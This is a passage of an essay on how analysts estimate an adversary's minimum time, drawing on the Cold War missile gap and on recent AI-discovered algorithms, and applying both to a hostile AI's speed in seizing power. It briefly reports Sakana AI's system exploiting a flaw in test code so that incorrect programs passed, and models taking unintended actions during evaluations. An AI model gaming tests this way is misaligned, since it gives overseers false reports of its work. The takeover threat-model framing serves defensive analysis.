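The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in late 1957. American analysts then began to overestimate how quickly the Soviets would build large numbers of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads to the United States.

The CIA later reviewed its own mistakes in a secret paper, since declassified, titled *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). In December 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961. A CIA (1959) paper moved that date to 1962, or possibly 1961. In February 1960, the agencies predicted 140 to 200 launchers for mid-1961. In September 1961, they estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25, and even that turned out to be somewhat high. The real force was therefore at most about a sixth of the lowest figure predicted the year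 before.

The analysts knew a lot about the Soviet missile because they could monitor its test flights. They had almost no evidence about how many the Soviets were making or where they were putting them, so the analysts reasoned from Soviet motives. The crucial question in the State Department's declassified *National Intelligence Estimate* from this period was whether Soviet leaders would think a rapid build-up in 1961 could give them enough of an advantage to impose their will. American bases would be vulnerable that year and much better protected afterwards, so the analysts expected the Soviets to hurry to gain an advantage.

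The CIA later concluded that the Soviets had decided some time in 1958 to build only a few of their first missiles, which were cumbersome, and to work on a better model. The Americans didn't know this at the time. CIA analysts also pointed out that large missiles were new to both countries, so nobody could be sure how long it took to put them into service in quantity (CIA 1961).

This error arose mostly because analysts didn't know what the Soviets had chosen to do. The December 1957 estimate was partly a claim that the Soviets were capable of having 500 missiles by a certain date. They never tried to build that many, so their small force in 1961 doesn't show whether they could have. But given the size of that force, the later prediction of a probable 140 to 200 launchers was wrong.

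British analysts had much the same intelligence as the Americans but estimated Soviet ICBMs more accurately because they started from different assumptions, so better information about the weapon would not necessarily have helped the Americans. The British did rather badly on shorter-range Soviet missiles. Aerial and satellite photography finally corrected the American figures, according to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*.

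For a defender, expecting an opponent too soon is safer than expecting one too late, but it still does harm. The estimates contributed to a political crisis, and two administrations made policy to counter a Soviet lead that did not exist. In a briefing he drafted in February 1961, Sherman Kent, the CIA official in charge of such estimates, said the agency would have preferred to give no numbers, but the threat was too serious for it to have that choice.

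Someone estimating how quickly a hostile AI could act is in a similar position. Even if the evidence cannot support a minimum time, a defender may still have to plan around some number, and choosing a short time will divert effort from other things.

### Remembered surprises and forgotten successes

These four estimates are famous because they were wrong, so we can't conclude from them that opponents usually move faster or slower than analysts expect.

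Suppose analysts make 1,000 estimates of an opponent's minimum time, and the opponent beats 50 of them. Historians later write about 45 of the 50 estimates that failed but only 19 of the 950 that held. A reader of these histories would know of 64 estimates, 70% of them failures, although only 5% of all the estimates failed.

Some past estimates were right. Gordin mentions that the Americans announced China's first nuclear test, in 1964, a few weeks before it happened. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) shows that American intelligence had expected a Soviet satellite to reach orbit by the end of 1957, so Sputnik, now a standard example of a surprise, surprised the public and the press but not the government. Gordin also notes that in almost 80 years no other country has built an atomic bomb faster than the Americans did, in three and a half years. This is true even though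 most of the later countries knew from the start that a bomb would work.

Some of the successes are less impressive than they look. Forecasts of the Soviet bomb ranged from two years to never, so at least one was bound to be nearly right. A lower bound can also hold simply because the opponent is in no hurry. If analysts in 1960 had said the Soviets could not have 100 missiles by mid-1961, events would have seemed to confirm it, whether or not Soviet factories could have built that many.

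To find out how often such estimates fail, someone would have to select all the estimates an agency made over some period, without knowing the results, and then check each one. They would have to score claims about the earliest possible date separately from claims about the most probable date, and exclude cases in which the opponent never tried to go fast. Until then, the famous failures are useful mainly for showing where a bound is likely to be wrong.

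### Opponents who were only human

In all three cases where analysts overestimated the time an opponent would need, the people who beat the estimate were no more intelligent than the people who made it. Guderian thought of using aircraft as artillery, and Marty, without mentioning aircraft, had warned that the Germans could attack within days. A more capable planner could presumably have found these methods too, and perhaps faster ones. The failures are therefore relevant to estimates of an AI opponent's speed, and if anything they understate how wrong those estimates could be.

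The successful estimates apply less well to a smarter adversary. Analysts could predict the Chinese test partly because the bomb's builders faced the same problems as earlier builders and solved them in similar ways. An estimate based on that similarity is unsupported when the opponent thinks differently. Human opponents also hesitate, quarrel and change their minds, and some estimates held only because this made the opponent slower than it could have been.

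However, the human opponents had advantages that an AI might lack. Guderian could call on close to 1,500 aircraft, and Stalin could order a whole economy to serve one project. Skipping a step often required a substitute, and both men had the resources to provide one. An AI without such resources would have to acquire them before it could take the same shortcut.

None of these opponents beat a minimum time set by physics. The German tanks still had to drive to the river, and the Soviets still had to run reactors to make plutonium. That may be why the errors differ so much in size. The Soviets beat the CIA's 31-month limit by about 13%, and the Germans crossed the Meuse in days rather than weeks. The people who factored Rivest's number needed less than a hundred-quadrillionth of the work he had expected, because a better method can remove nearly all the steps of a calculation. Three well-known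 cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that analysts should be most suspicious of a minimum time for a step that consists of working something out.

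## What AI search has done to accepted limits in computing

Rivest's estimate for his coded message failed because later methods removed most of the steps. Computer scientists can state limits on the number of steps exactly, and AI systems have recently found methods that people had missed. Computing is therefore a good field for studying how AI search affects accepted limits.

Computer scientists describe a method by how its number of steps grows with the size of the problem. If a method takes about *n*² steps on a list of *n* numbers, its *exponent* is 2, and doubling the list roughly quadruples the steps. As with times, the best known exponent is only the best so far until someone proves a lower bound.

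Even in a tiny problem, people can mistake the best known method for the best possible one. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the textbook way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices uses eight multiplications. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), the mathematician Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that eight were necessary, couldn't find a proof, and eventually realized that seven are enough. Mathematicians have since proved that six are not enough.

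### Two hypotheses that fell in October 2026

In the 3SUM problem, a computer must decide whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero. The textbook method sorts the list, then takes each number in turn and looks for two others that cancel it, starting with the smallest and the largest. If the total is too high, it moves down from the largest, and if the total is too low, it moves up from the smallest. Each of the *n* searches takes at most about *n* steps, so the whole method takes about *n*² steps.

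The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every pair of places on a map of *n* places. Textbook methods take about *n*³ steps. In decades of work on both problems, researchers found small savings but never lowered either exponent.

They turned this failure into two hypotheses, that no method for 3SUM has an exponent below 2 and that no method for APSP has one below 3. They then showed that fast methods for many other problems would give fast methods for 3SUM or APSP, so anyone who believed the hypotheses could conclude that the other problems were hard too. Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, in *Hardness for Triangle Problems under Even More Believable Hypotheses*, built on versions of the two hypotheses that allow any real numbers, not only integers.

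On 10 August 2026, an online catalogue of open problems still listed *n*³ as the record for *Exact-Weight Triangle*. A lower exponent for this problem would refute both the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented a method with a lower exponent. The method solves 3SUM in about *n*^1.9992 steps and APSP in about *n*^2.9995, and a variant also refutes the "even more believable" versions of the hypotheses.

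An internal Anthropic model discovered the method. An employee had asked it to verify and improve cryptographic designs that relied on a related problem being hard, and the model found a faster way to solve the problem instead. It worked without human input and produced 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more text than a hundred long books. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and extended the result, and Anthropic confirmed the main theorems with the proof checker Lean.

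### How the new method avoids the old limit

Researchers already knew how to turn both problems into multiplying an *N* × *D* matrix by a *D* × *N* matrix. The product has *N*² entries, but only some of them matter, say *N*²/√*D*. Computing each of those entries separately takes *D* multiplications, or *N*²√*D* in total. A method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 computes the whole product in about *N*² steps. Many researchers thought it plausible that no method could be faster.

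Coppersmith's method repeatedly splits the job into smaller jobs. The new method skips every branch that contributes only to unwanted entries. The wanted entries share most of the branches they need, so the total falls to about *N*²/*D*^0.063. Without that overlap, they could easily have needed almost every branch, and skipping the rest would have saved nothing. The new method is fast without computing the whole product, which people had assumed was necessary.

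The algebra behind Coppersmith's method dates from 1981, so the main ingredient had been available for 45 years. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar ideas without success, starting from other algebraic identities. By Dellsén's signs, the search for faster methods should have been sensitive, since many skilled people had worked on it for decades. It still missed a method that people could understand and simplify within weeks of seeing it.

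Computer scientists had proved that some kinds of method need about *n*² steps for 3SUM or *n*³ for APSP. Those proofs are still correct. The 3SUM proof covers methods that learn about the numbers only by testing whether a combination of three of them is positive, negative or zero. The new method scrambles the numbers and counts triangles in a network, so the proof does not apply to it.

A 2019 result had already given reason to doubt that premise. Other researchers showed that about *n* log² *n* tests are enough if each test may involve six numbers instead of three. That count leaves out the work of choosing the tests, so the result did not provide a fast method, but it did show that much of the difficulty came from the restriction to three numbers.

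Alman and Vassilevska Williams use similar clues to discuss which hypotheses might need other techniques to refute. One such hypothesis is that deciding whether a logical formula with *n* variables can be true takes close to 2ⁿ steps. 3SUM and APSP had long been known to be much easier in certain more powerful models of computing, but nobody has found comparable shortcuts for the formula problem in those models. An analyst could test an assumed minimum time similarly, by giving the imagined adversary one extra ability at a time and seeing whether the minimum drops sharply.

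### How much time the refutation saves

Ignoring constant factors, the new method reduces the work for 3SUM by a factor of *n*^0.0008. For a billion numbers, that factor is 10^(9 × 0.0008), or about 1.017, a gain of 1.7%. Halving the work would require *n* to be 2^1250, or about 10^376, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

Constant factors cancel even this gain. If each step of the new method took twice as long as a step of the old one, the new method would not be faster until *n* reached 10^376, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the real constants as enormous. A defender who had relied on 3SUM taking a long time would have lost a supposed guarantee but would still have as much time as before.

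But the exponents can fall further. The same method saves 0.0017 on the exponent of the triangle problem in the August catalogue. Converting 3SUM into that problem preserves about half of the saving, and converting APSP preserves about a third. Researchers had designed these conversions to show that problems were hard, so they had little reason to make the conversions efficient. Nobody yet knows how low the true exponents are.

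Small changes to an exponent can matter more when the exponent includes the size of the problem. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to results from an internal OpenAI model, lists a method that takes about 2^(0.49*n*) steps to decide whether some of *n* numbers add up to a target. The classic method takes about 2^(0.5*n*). For 100 numbers, the new method takes about half as many steps, ignoring constant factors.

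### The exponent of matrix multiplication

AI search lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication by much more, and then proved that it cannot go lower. The textbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications. Strassen's method for small matrices, applied to blocks within larger ones, reduces the exponent to about 2.81. François Le Gall, a computer scientist at Nagoya University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that improvements since 1987 had been "small and … extremely difficult to obtain". In 2026 the record was 2.371177. OpenAI's model reduced it to 2.258 in September and to 9/4, or 2.25, in October.

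The table shows what these exponents mean for matrices with a million rows, leaving out constant factors.

| Method or expectation | Exponent | Multiplications for *n* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook method | 3 | 10¹⁸ |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Record before September 2026 | 2.371 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 3.2 × 10¹³ |
| What many researchers expected to be possible | 2 | 10¹² |

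The October result cuts the work to about a fifth of what the earlier record allowed. OpenAI's proof shows that there are methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4, but it does not construct one. Someone might similarly prove that a rival can have a factory in 45 days without knowing how. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) lists "existence instead of construction" among the recurring patterns in 38 groups of OpenAI's results. So an upper bound does not always come with a plan that defenders could study.

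Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, supplied an explicit method at the end of October. It packs several multiplications of polynomials together, so that *c* multiplications produce *c* + 2 results, at the cost of slightly longer polynomials. For any chosen *c*, the exponent can come as close as one likes to

(3/2) × ln(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / ln(1 + 2/*c*).

With *c* = 10 this is 2.367, below the old record. With *c* = 100 it is 2.261, and as *c* grows it approaches (3/2) × (3/2) = 9/4. Pass calls the method "galactic" because its constant factors are so large that nobody would use it on a real computer.

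The formula never goes below 9/4, but that alone does not limit other methods. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that OpenAI's October ingredients cannot give a better exponent. Their result limits one family of methods, just as the shortest time among the plans on an analyst's list limits only those plans.

On 24 November OpenAI proved the lower bound for all methods that use ordinary arithmetic. Maier (2026) explains the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If some method had an exponent below 9/4, mathematicians could use it repeatedly to shrink a kind of network that checks whether all the items in a list are different. A separate proof shows that these networks cannot shrink below a certain size, so no such method exists. The argument doesn't list the possible methods, and it also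 applies to methods that no human could think of.

For matrices with a million rows, the theorem requires at least *n*^(9/4)/2, or 1.6 × 10¹³, multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. Many experts had hoped for an exponent of 2, which would have meant about a thirtieth of the work. In this case people had overestimated what a perfect planner could do.

Lean has checked that the exponent is 9/4. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the code for the network part, which two separate checking programs accepted. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians found a further lower bound in that part that researchers had sought since the 1970s. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had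 already included new lower bounds for another calculation. AI search can therefore help defenders prove limits and help opponents get around them.

The 9/4 bound applies to methods that must multiply any two matrices exactly. Computing only part of the product may take far fewer steps, and the new 3SUM method depends on this.

### Total work and elapsed time

Converting a number of steps into a length of time requires knowing how many steps can run at once. Suppose a processor does a billion steps a second. With a billion numbers, the textbook method for 3SUM takes 10¹⁸ steps, or about 32 years. Ignoring constant factors, the October discovery would save six months. A second processor would save 16 years, because the searches for different numbers are independent. A million processors would finish in about 17 minutes, not counting the time to sort the list and distribute it.

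Let *W* be the total number of steps, *L* the number of steps on the critical path, and *p* the number of processors. The calculation takes at least *W*/*p* rounds and at least *L* rounds. For textbook multiplication of matrices with a million rows and columns, *W* is about 10¹⁸. But with enough processors, all the multiplications can happen in one round, and adding the results in pairs takes another 20, so *L* is 21. A method that lowers *W* helps an adversary who is short of processors but may not help one who has plenty.

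The proved bound of 1.6 × 10¹³ multiplications therefore gives a minimum time only if we assume a hardware speed and number of machines. One machine doing a trillion multiplications a second would need at least 16 seconds, and a thousand such machines would need at least 16 milliseconds. Even a single processor handles many bits at once, and the computer scientist Erik Demaine and two colleagues found 3SUM methods whose speed-up grows with almost the square of the parallelism a machine allows.

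Some calculations are harder to split among processors. When a computer repeatedly squares a number, divides by a fixed number and keeps the remainder, each round needs the result of the one before. Cryptographers use long chains of these rounds to make puzzles that should take a set time to solve, however many processors the solver has. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. Anyone who knows the factors of the fixed number already has one, so the delay may hold for most people but fail against an opponent who has stolen the factors.

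### Checking a claim against the hardware

Hardware limits can also expose false claims of speed. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced that its AI system could write programs for graphics chips that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary ones. Sakana listed one program, which multiplied triangular matrices (those with only zeros on one side of the diagonal), as about 150 times as fast as the standard program. Users who ran it found it was about three times slower than the standard program. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the test code that let some programs avoid the check for correct answers.

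A rough calculation would have revealed the error. With ordinary methods, the zeros let a program skip about five sixths of the multiplications, which makes it at most six times as fast. The remaining factor of 25 would have to come from better use of the chip, which is possible only if the standard program used 4% or less of the chip's capacity. Standard programs for large matrices usually use far more.

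This check depends on knowing both the chip's capacity and the least work the job requires. If the figure for the work is only the least that any known method needs, a speed that looks impossible could mean that the AI has found a better method. A proved lower bound on the work rules that out, so a result faster than the bound allows must be an error or the solution to a different problem.

Sakana's system found a way to score well that its designers had not planned for. Anthropic similarly reported in October 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions during evaluations and internal use.

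### Searches that found less

Published discoveries don't show how often AI search fails. According to 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 research questions and published 375 groups of results. That suggests roughly one success in eleven, although a group may not correspond to exactly one question. After OpenAI announced ten results in August, its researcher Noam Brown wrote in a post that the company had also tried other major problems without success (quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*).

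*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which the researchers knew that a better answer existed. Two AI models tried to invent a way of training AI that would match a recent human method they had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The better one achieved 15% of the human method's improvement.

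If a defender asks an AI to look for faster hostile plans and it finds none, such plans may still exist. Epoch AI's models missed a method that certainly existed, so this kind of search may have low sensitivity, in Dellsén's terms. But the test used only one invention, and a model that misses one method might find another that people have missed.

Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models in October averaged 65% when scored against the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. Epoch AI tested newer models in November and found that they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts in research tasks. An opponent with these habits would often choose a plan that analysts had already listed.

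Xie found that many of OpenAI's proofs apply established methods in new settings, and the 3SUM method also adapts a known one. A planner who knows every published technique and tries each in unfamiliar places may likewise find plans that nobody has listed, using only ideas that people could understand. Like Stanford's historical cases, these mathematical discoveries are much weaker evidence for plans beyond human understanding than for plans that nobody has listed.

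New models may also soon succeed where current ones fail. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of the tasks models can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months.

### From mathematics to the physical world

A proof checker can show within minutes or hours whether an AI's argument works, and a failed attempt wastes little. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* distinguishes such easily verified tasks from more open-ended research. It describes two case studies in which AI agents did all the engineering for an unpublished research project but produced results that the original researchers rejected. The agents in Epoch AI's test also had to run experiments, though only on computers. A plan that needs new machines or materials also requires slower tests, so success in mathematics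 is a poor guide to how quickly an AI could make such a plan work.

The size of the gains does not carry over either, because a planner who has to build something still faces physical limits. The mistake computer scientists made carries over much better. For decades they believed in a minimum that did not exist, even though they had exact definitions of the problem and of the permitted steps. Analysts who time a plan to seize power have no complete list of permitted steps, and they often cannot say exactly what the opponent must achieve. They therefore have more ways to mistake a familiar step for a required one, and no proof checker to use to find the error.

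The 9/4 theorem depends on a precisely defined problem, which such analysts lack. Its proof covers every method because arithmetic has only four operations and the required output is exact. To prove a similar minimum for a physical plan, an analyst would have to define the goal as precisely and replace the four operations with physical laws.
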